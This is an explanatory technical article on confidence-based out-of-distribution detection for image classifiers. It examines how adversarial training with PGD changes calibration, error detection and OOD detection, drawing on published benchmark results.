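# Reliability of confidence-based out-of-distribution detection after adversarial training

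## Confidence monitors and adversarial training: the background

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It has no option for "none of these", so a picture of something outside the list still gets a label from the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting such inputs, and the simplest method flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust to small changes that an attacker makes to an input to force a wrong answer. It also changes the confidence values that this detection method relies on.

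*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, gives a simple example. The dataset CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it can label an airplane correctly but not an apple, because "apple" is not one of its classes. The airplane photograph is a familiar (in-distribution) input, meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the apple is an unfamiliar (OOD) input. A runtime monitor is a rule that scores each input while the classifier is in use and either accepts it or raises an alarm. It should raise an alarm for the apple.

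### Logits, softmax and two confidence scores

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every exponential is positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, maxᵢ pᵢ. Predictive entropy summarises the whole distribution:

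H = − Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches ln K when K classes share it equally. An MSP monitor therefore raises an alarm when its score is low, and an entropy monitor does so when its score is high. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the classifier has only the classes airplane, bird and truck.

| Input | Logits | Probabilities | MSP | Entropy (maximum 1.10) |
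|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Apple | (1.5, 1, 0.8) | 0.48, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.05 |

Both scores separate the two pictures easily. They usually agree, but they can differ because entropy depends on all the class probabilities and MSP only on the largest. For example, the probabilities (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) have a higher MSP than (0.5, 0.5, 0) but also a higher entropy (1.00 against 0.69), so the two monitors would disagree about which prediction is more confident.

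Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (14, 11, 10) give the same probabilities as (4, 1, 0), because adding 10 to each logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Doubling (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) widens the gaps and raises the MSP from 0.94 to 0.997. Temperature scaling changes the gaps by dividing all logits by a number T before the softmax. A training method that widens or narrows the gaps will change every confidence score, even if the predicted classes stay the same.

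### Setting the threshold and measuring detection

A score becomes a monitor once it has a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the common rule of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. An engineer can take 1,000 familiar images that were not used in training, compute the MSP of each, and set the threshold just above the fiftieth-lowest score. If that score is 0.60, the airplane at 0.94 passes and the apple at 0.48 sets off the alarm. The rule requires no unfamiliar images and fixes the rate of unnecessary alarms at 5% in advance, but it does not control how many unfamiliar images pass.

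FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. This definition follows Liang and colleagues, who treat familiar inputs as the positive class. A false positive is then an unfamiliar input that the monitor wrongly accepts, which may confuse readers used to smoke detectors or medical tests, where a false positive is an unnecessary alarm. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so their false positives are unnecessary alarms and their FPR95 has a different meaning. Two tables that report FPR95 may therefore not be comparable.

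AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both the threshold and the naming problem. It is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar inputs have MSPs of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.70 and 0.48, the familiar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

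A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95, and the FPR95 is the more relevant figure for a monitor that runs at a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues measured plain MSP on a DenseNet, a common network design, trained on CIFAR-10. Against cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday images in 200 classes, the AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar. With the same design trained on CIFAR-100, a sibling dataset with 100 classes, and tested on random Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 81.8% and the FPR95 was 95.4%. Most familiar images scored higher than the noise, but the FPR95 threshold is set low enough to accept 95% of familiar images, and nearly all the noise scored above it.

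Architecture also affects detection. On CIFAR-10 against the same kind of noise, MSP had an FPR95 of 12.3% on the DenseNet and 0.3% on a Wide ResNet of similar accuracy. A comparison between standard and adversarial training is therefore hard to interpret unless both networks have the same architecture.

### Near and far OOD

Some unfamiliar inputs are much harder to spot than others. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the usual distinction between semantic shift, which introduces new classes, and covariate shift, which keeps the known classes but changes how they look, through lighting, style or image quality. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses this distinction to define its categories. Near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the apple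 is near OOD because it is another small photograph of an object, while a handwritten digit or a patch of texture is far OOD.

Zhang and colleagues report these AUROC values for MSP on networks with standard training, meaning training on unperturbed examples only:

| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 90.1% |
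| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 85.2% |

ImageNet-1K contains 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. Far OOD is easier to detect than near OOD in three rows and slightly harder on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from how Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far. They found no clean way to do it by meaning, so they used how well detectors did on each dataset.

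A blurry airplane is still an airplane, so by this definition a monitor should accept it. Confidence monitors often reject such images because confidence can be low for reasons other than novelty. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the in-distribution images in the ImageNet-1K test, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

### The MSP baseline, and two tasks that are easy to confuse

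Confidence monitoring in this form goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to predict both whether a trained classifier will get an input wrong and whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an AUROC of 93% at separating correct from incorrect answers, and 95% at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. They also tried a score that measures how far the softmax output lies from uniform. That distance equals ln K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs as entropy does, and its results were close to those of MSP.

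The same experiments showed that high confidence can be misleading. A handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%. MSP still worked as a detector because correct answers on familiar inputs scored even higher. A monitor needs only this ordering. Calibration error measures a separate property, whether answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Detection was weak when the ordering was weak. For example, a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblog text, and the AUROC was 61%.

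Neighbouring fields work on versions of the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats OOD detection with several classes as closely equivalent to open-set recognition, and novelty detection as the extreme case with one known class. MSP has lasted partly because it takes almost no computation. It also remains competitive on near OOD. Zhang and colleagues found that the best add-on to the standard network scored 78.2% on ImageNet-1K, two points above MSP. On far OOD, the best add-on beat MSP by more than ten points.

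Hendrycks and Gimpel's two questions need separate answers, even if the same score is used for both. A bird photograph that the classifier labels "airplane" is an error on a familiar input, while the apple is an unfamiliar input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should discard wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. In their experiments, very good OOD detection results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the best error detector. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal and points out that even the training data often contains images the classifier gets wrong.

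*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds the reverse case, in which a model handles some OOD inputs correctly. Whether this can happen depends on how OOD is defined. If it means only inputs from classes outside the classifier's label set, the classifier will mislabel all of them. If it also includes known classes in a new style, the classifier may well be right, and an alarm would discard a correct prediction.

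A third task is to reject unfamiliar inputs that an attacker has altered to make the monitor accept them. A monitor that succeeds at either of the first two tasks may still fail at this one.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The attacks considered here add a small change δ to an input x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, counts an attack as successful if it makes the classifier's top class wrong while δ stays within an allowed set. The usual set contains every change of size at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size means the largest change to any single pixel value in the ℓ∞ norm, and the Euclidean length of the whole change in the ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR-10, the leaderboard uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ (8 levels on the ordinary 0–255 brightness scale) and 0.5 in ℓ2. Researchers choose budgets small enough that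 the true label should stay the same.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the training distribution. Standard training solves the same problem without the inner maximum.

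The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p for the correct class. An airplane image with logits (4, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.07. A perturbation that changed the logits to (1.5, 1, 0.8) would raise the loss to 0.74, though the classifier would still predict "airplane". Adversarial training penalises this drop in the correct class's probability, which is also the probability an MSP monitor uses whenever the classifier is right.

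The inner step looks for the worst perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the loss. The update moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved beyond the budget to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with brightness 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128.

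The outer step trains on the perturbed image with its original label, updating the weights to reduce the loss. The cycle then repeats with new perturbations computed against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions and exact maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell consistently during training.

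PGD may miss the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD finds about the worst that gradient-based attacks can find. Croce and colleagues stress that accuracy under any such attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

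Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way scored 87.3% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, while the same architecture scored 95.2% on unmodified images after standard training. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant called TRADES. Its loss combines a term for accuracy on the unperturbed input with a term that keeps predictions on the unperturbed and perturbed inputs close, and a parameter sets the balance between them.

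The loss of accuracy itself limits error detection. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs rejects 5 in every 100. With standard training, about 4.8 in 100 answers are wrong, so a perfect ranking could catch them all. After adversarial training, 12.7 in 100 are wrong, and at least 7.7 of those must get past the monitor however good its score is. The effect on unfamiliar inputs is harder to predict from the training objective, which averages only over the training distribution. That distribution doesn't include unfamiliar inputs such as apples, so any change in confidence on them is a side effect.

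### Why a deployer would want both

Adversarial training and confidence thresholds address different failures. A classifier with no "apple" class still lacks one after adversarial training, and an attack that produces a confident wrong answer will pass a confidence threshold. A system that faces both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs therefore has a reason to use both safeguards.

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) recommend this combination in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*. Their protocol, ML-On-Rails, adds a set of checks to a deployed model. It compares the MSP with a threshold to catch OOD inputs, and it defends against attacks with adversarial training and an auxiliary model meant to detect them. The team surveyed 30 people with experience of machine-learning systems, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. When asked for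 their top five problems in production, 19 named silent failures (wrong answers with no warning), 17 named OOD data and 9 named adversarial attacks. After seeing an example of the protocol at work, 24 agreed that its OOD check was effective, and 20 said the same of its attack safeguard.

The survey used a small convenience sample recruited through contacts, social media and mailing lists, and respondents gave opinions on an illustration. It is evidence that practitioners find the pairing sensible, but it did not measure detection rates. Respondents also rated each safeguard separately, whereas in a running system the MSP check uses the outputs of a network that adversarial training has already changed.

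## What adversarial training does to confidence on familiar inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less confident about familiar inputs, whether its answer is right or wrong. A two-class linear classifier shows why, because the worst attack on it has an exact formula. Studies of image classifiers confirm the drop in confidence, but some find that it improves calibration and others find that it worsens it. The findings differ mostly because the studies use different definitions, perturbation budgets and standard networks for comparison.

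### A linear classifier under attack

Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts class +1 when f(x) is positive and class −1 when it is negative. f(x) is the gap between the two logits, so the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−|f(x)|)). For an input with label y, either +1 or −1, the margin y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))).

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each input value by at most ε. A change δ alters the margin by y w·δ. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves each value xᵢ by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of y wᵢ, which takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. Over all values the reduction is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁ for short. The loss under the worst attack is therefore:

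log(1 + exp(−(y f(x) − ε‖w‖₁)))

Minimising this loss amounts to logistic regression on attacked inputs. With enough data and a model of the right form, logistic regression learns probabilities that match how often each class occurs in its training data. The classifier's confidence therefore reflects its error rate under attack. The classifier makes fewer errors on clean, unmodified inputs, so the same confidence is too low for them.

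For example, suppose the input is a single measurement x, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, and the classes are equally common. With unlimited data, standard training gives f(x) = 2x. An attacker with ε = 0.5 moves the two means to +0.5 and −0.5, and adversarial training gives f(x) = x. For a clean input at x = 1, the true probability of class +1 is 0.88. The standard classifier's confidence equals this probability, while the adversarially trained classifier's confidence is only 0.73.

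| Training | Inputs | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, f(x) = 2x | Clean | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Standard, f(x) = 2x | Attacked | 69.1% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, f(x) = x | Clean | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial, f(x) = x | Attacked | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Adversarial training removed the overconfidence under attack but made the classifier underconfident on clean inputs. It did not change how confidence ranks the inputs. In both classifiers, confidence is lowest near x = 0 and rises further away, so it separates right from wrong answers on clean inputs equally well, with an AUROC of about 80%.

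With more than one feature, adversarial training can also change the ranking. For example, a second, independent measurement could have means of +0.3 and −0.3 and the same standard deviation. The attacker can shift it by 0.5, which is enough to make it point to the wrong class on average, so adversarial training gives it a weight of zero. Clean accuracy then falls from 85.2% to 84.1% because the second measurement carried some information. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews theoretical work that finds adversarial training in linear settings increases robustness but lowers standard accuracy.

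Only the intuition carries over to deep networks. The damage an attack can do varies from one input to the next, PGD only approximates the worst case, and a large network may fit its training examples so closely that it is confident about them even under attack. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss without explicitly enforcing calibration under perturbation. If the confidence of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean images matched its accuracy under attack, that confidence would be about 41 points too low, but measured gaps are typically smaller.

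### Calibration error, overconfidence and underconfidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes as the expected absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. To compute it, a researcher sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

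ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose 80 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with 90% average confidence and 95% accuracy, and the other 20 fall in a bin with 60% average confidence and 50% accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. Croce and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Most of a well-trained network's predictions fall in the top few bins, so some researchers prefer an adaptive version with the same number of predictions in every bin.

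The ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. In the example, confidence is too low in the first bin and too high in the second, and both gaps add to the total. A classifier is usually called overconfident if its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is below it.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, use the same words differently. Their overconfidence, o, is the average confidence on wrong predictions. Their underconfidence, u, is the average of 1 minus the confidence on right predictions. The two usages are connected by a simple identity:

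average confidence − accuracy = o · P(wrong) − u · P(right)

By this second definition, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has some of both. In the linear example, the standard classifier is calibrated on clean inputs, yet its average confidence is 71% when it is wrong. Adversarial training lowers that figure to 62%, which makes the classifier less overconfident in Grabinski's sense, but it also worsens calibration, raising the ECE from 0 to 10.6%.

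### Two studies of the same leaderboard

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 adversarially trained networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard of RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared each one with a network of the same architecture trained without adversarial training or extra data. They recorded confidence on clean images and on images attacked with PGD and Squares. Squares has no access to the network's internals and changes the image at random, within a budget, until the predicted label changes.

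On clean CIFAR images, the standard networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, including the wrong ones. The adversarially trained (robust) networks were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong. Under the PGD attack, the standard networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right. The robust networks' average confidence hardly changed under the Squares attack, while that of the standard networks varied widely.

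The pairs are not perfectly matched. Some robust networks were trained on extra data. Standard networks usually have higher clean accuracy, but one large Wide ResNet reached 91.1% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, against 87.9% for its standard counterpart. Differences within such a pair may partly reflect how well each network was trained. The lower confidence of robust networks is still hard to dismiss, since it appears across many architectures and training methods.

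Croce and colleagues examined calibration on the same leaderboard and appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 4% on clean images, while the ℓ∞-robust networks averaged 21%. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, since the temperature that minimised their ECE was below 1, which raises confidence. The only overconfident networks were the standard one and one trained with a method designed to maximise the margin.

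Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. If a training method lowers every confidence value, average confidence on mistakes falls, the drop that Grabinski and colleagues observed. Correct predictions on clean images far outnumber mistakes, so the same change can leave average confidence well below accuracy, as Croce and colleagues found. Grabinski and colleagues also note that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

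Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.67 for standard CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and 0.19 for robust ones. Under the usual definition, an accurate, overconfident classifier cannot have an ECE as high as 0.67. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so in a bin where confidence is too high, the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the bin's error rate. ECE averages these gaps across bins, weighted by bin size, so it cannot exceed the overall error rate, which was about 5% for most of these standard networks. The 4% measured by Croce and colleagues is within that limit.

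The likely explanation is an exponent in the definition of the ECE. Grabinski and colleagues raise each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root. The usual ECE has p = 1, but they do not state which value they used. A large p gives most of the weight to the bins with the largest gaps, even if those bins hold few images. At 95% accuracy, an overconfident classifier could reach 0.67 only with p above about 7. The reported ECE also stays between 0.66 and 0.68 on clean, PGD and Squares images, although PGD makes most of the standard networks' answers wrong, which should sharply raise the usual ECE. These values should not be compared with ordinary ECEs. The results on average confidence and error detection do not depend on p.

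The most extreme ECE in the RobustBench data was 70%, for a network by Pang and colleagues. Its accuracy was about 85%, which implies an average confidence near 15%, barely above the 10% minimum for ten classes. The network normalises features and weights, which limits how far apart the logits can be. Grabinski and colleagues found unusually low confidence in this architecture with and without adversarial training, so the design accounts for much of the error.

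### The effect of the perturbation budget

The size of the budget matters as much as whether a network had adversarial training at all. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture, ResNet-50, but differ in training. The set includes a series with PGD adversarial training at increasing budgets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives these results on clean images:

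| ℓ∞ budget in training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 76.2% | 3.62% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 1.23% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 2.78% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 4.80% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 8.92% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 13.28% |

Compared with standard training, the smallest budget cuts the calibration error to a third, and the largest more than triples it. In the ℓ2 series, ECE also falls at first, from 3.50% at a budget of zero to 1.58% at 0.5, then climbs to 9.06% at 3 and 12.65% at 5. The zero-budget control has an ECE close to that of the original standard network, so the improvement at small budgets comes from the perturbations and not from some other detail of the training code.

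Standard training usually leaves deep networks overconfident, whereas the linear classifier above started out calibrated. This could explain the pattern if a small budget removes the excess confidence and a larger one pushes confidence below accuracy. The table alone cannot confirm that change, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The temperatures that Croce and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, because they show that most networks trained at the leaderboard's budget were underconfident. One of their ℓ2-robust networks was better calibrated than the standard one, with an ECE of 1.41% against 3.71%, but most ℓ2-robust networks were worse.

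The ImageNet results also allow a direct check of the exponent problem. Grabinski and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy and a robust one with 63.9%, which closely match the networks in the first and fifth rows of the table. They reported a lower ECE for the robust networks, but the ordinary ECE in the table is more than twice as high for the robust one. Because the networks are so similar, the conflict more likely comes from how ECE was calculated than from how the networks were trained.

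The choice of standard network can also reverse the result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) repeated Grabinski and colleagues' comparison on three ImageNet architectures. The average ECE was 27.2% for the standard networks and 8.8% for the robust ones, so adversarial training seemed to improve calibration greatly. The robust figure agrees with the 8.92% in the table, but the standard figure is far above 3.62%. Krumpl and colleagues measured an ECE of 41.27% for a ResNet-50 trained with a newer TorchVision recipe that uses strong regularisation. If Hesse and colleagues' standard group included such networks, the improvement would come from a badly calibrated baseline.

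On a broader set of 11 pairs, Hesse and colleagues found slightly worse calibration after adversarial training. Their error measure, which combines the ECE with an adaptive error computed class by class, rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068. This is weak evidence, because the difference was significant only at p < 0.2. Across all 326 networks in their study, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. A deployer therefore cannot infer how well calibrated a network is from its robustness.

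Recent work has developed training methods specifically to improve calibration. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, argue that researchers have rarely addressed underconfidence. They generate examples that expose it and train on them together with ordinary adversarial examples. *LiST* (2026) builds calibration into the training of robust networks and reports calibrated outputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Under a strong attack with perturbations of up to 2/255, its method had the highest accuracy of those compared and a lower ECE than existing baselines. These results suggest that robust models need not be poorly calibrated.

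### Confidence as a warning of mistakes

An error monitor depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it can still work on an underconfident network. If a robust network has a confidence of 0.70 on most right answers and 0.40 on most mistakes, its calibration may be poor, but a threshold between the two values will catch most mistakes.

On average across the CIFAR networks that Grabinski and colleagues tested, confidence separated right from wrong answers on clean images about equally well for standard and robust (adversarially trained) networks. Under PGD attacks, it separated them only for the robust networks. Grabinski and colleagues also give AUROC values for individual CIFAR-10 networks. Two of the robust networks have modified components. One uses a downsampling step that removes fine detail more cleanly, and the other uses activation functions learned during training.

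| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified downsampling | 89.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Standard | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learned activations | 89.7% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

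In these examples, ordinary adversarial training lowers AUROC on clean images by four to five points. The modified components recover some of this loss, and modified downsampling recovers nearly all of it, but each result comes from a single comparison. Under PGD, the standard networks' AUROC is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because their wrong answers usually have higher confidence than their right ones. A confidence threshold would then discard mainly correct predictions.

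The high values under attack call for some caution. Squares stops once the label changes, so many of the wrong answers it produces probably have low confidence, which makes them easy to flag. PGD is close to the attack used to train most of the robust networks, and Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to such attacks. They also judge the two kinds of network about equally good at flagging errors under Squares, despite the gap in the table. An attacker can also target the confidence score itself, and *LiST* cites earlier work in which such attacks worsened calibration without changing accuracy.

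Grabinski and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions. Robust networks were much less confident in their mistakes than standard ones, and their confidence was on average a better guide to errors. They did worse on corruptions that change the colours or contrast of the whole image, such as fog and brightness changes. On clean ImageNet photographs, the standard network's confidence was the best guide to its errors, but a large robust network did best under both attacks.

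MSP also separated right from wrong predictions across the 56 ResNet-50s of Krumpl and colleagues, with an AUROC of 84.75%. Many of these networks had no adversarial training, so the figure does not isolate its effect, but it shows that MSP can flag errors under very different training methods.

Confidence can still be useful for spotting mistakes on familiar inputs after adversarial training, although lower clean accuracy means there are more mistakes to catch.

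## How much detection of unmodified unfamiliar inputs is lost

Adversarial training makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, even when no attacker has altered them. How much harder depends mainly on the perturbation budget used in training. On ImageNet, the smallest ℓ2 budgets lower the average AUROC by less than one point, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers it by 18 points. Published results seem to conflict, since some researchers found that monitors nearly stopped working and others found little change. The results differ less when the networks being compared have similar training strength.

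### Large losses on CIFAR-10

An early study, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020), tested six detectors with a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, then repeated the test after PGD adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The unfamiliar inputs were 1,000 images from each of six sources: handwritten digits (MNIST), three sets of photographs (VOC12, ImageNet and Internet Photos) and two kinds of random noise.

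Four of the detectors depend on the classifier. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their MSP measurements, is the closest to a plain confidence monitor. It adds temperature scaling to MSP and slightly changes the input in the direction that raises confidence. Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure train the classifier to be uncertain on a collected set of unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal activations are from those of the nearest training class. The other two detectors, an autoencoder and Deep-SVDD, do not use the classifier, so adversarially training it cannot affect them.

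The table gives the FPR95 in percent, before and after adversarial training:

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet Photos | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 24.7 → 72.8 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 | 12.1 → 100.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 → 55.2 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 → 71.9 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 31.1 → 68.6 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 0.0 → 93.7 | 0.0 → 99.9 |
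| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 9.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Autoencoder (no classifier) | 0.0 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deep-SVDD (no classifier) | 59.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 97.9 | 18.4 | 0.0 |

Before adversarial training, ODIN accepted about 247 of the 1,000 ImageNet pictures as familiar. Afterwards it accepted 728, more than either detector that doesn't use the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector also got much worse on ImageNet and VOC12, but it still rejected all the noise and nearly all the MNIST digits. Its half-percentage-point change on MNIST is well within sampling error for 1,000 images.

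After adversarial training, ODIN detected noise no better than a score unrelated to familiarity would. Such a score would accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs at this threshold, and ODIN accepted nearly all the noise. Similar failures occurred without adversarial training. On a DenseNet with standard training, Outlier Exposure accepted 99.5% of the Gaussian noise. ODIN accepted all the noise when Tiny ImageNet replaced CIFAR-10 as the training data. Results on noise therefore vary too much between networks to isolate the effect of adversarial training.

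The results on photographs are more convincing. Adversarial training raised ODIN's FPR95 by 41 to 48 points on the three sets of photographs, compared with 4.5 to 11.2 points for switching from the Wide ResNet to the DenseNet. However, Song and colleagues tested only one budget and did not report results for plain MSP or the variation between training runs.

### Smaller losses with ℓ2 training

Croce and colleagues followed up this result with the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. They used MSP to separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of textures. Various forms of ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered the AUROC compared with standard training. Extra training data could improve detection in standard networks but did not improve it similarly in robust ones. But the ℓ2-robust networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as the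 standard network.

This does not mean that ℓ2 training is harmless, because the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget is much smaller than its ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

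The leaderboard networks differ in more than their budgets. The best ℓ2-robust network was 95.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.8% for the standard one, so better training may have offset some of the harm to detection.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) make a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They trained a standard network and two ℓ2-robust networks with the same architecture on each of four datasets, then tested MSP on several sets of unfamiliar images. One of the four datasets, Restricted ImageNet, uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

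| Training data | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.2% | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 94.0% | 92.7% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 90.8% | 88.9% | 55.8% |
| SVHN | None | 97.3% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| SVHN | 0.25 | 96.7% | 97.0% | 49.1% |
| SVHN | 0.5 | 94.4% | 91.0% | 67.1% |
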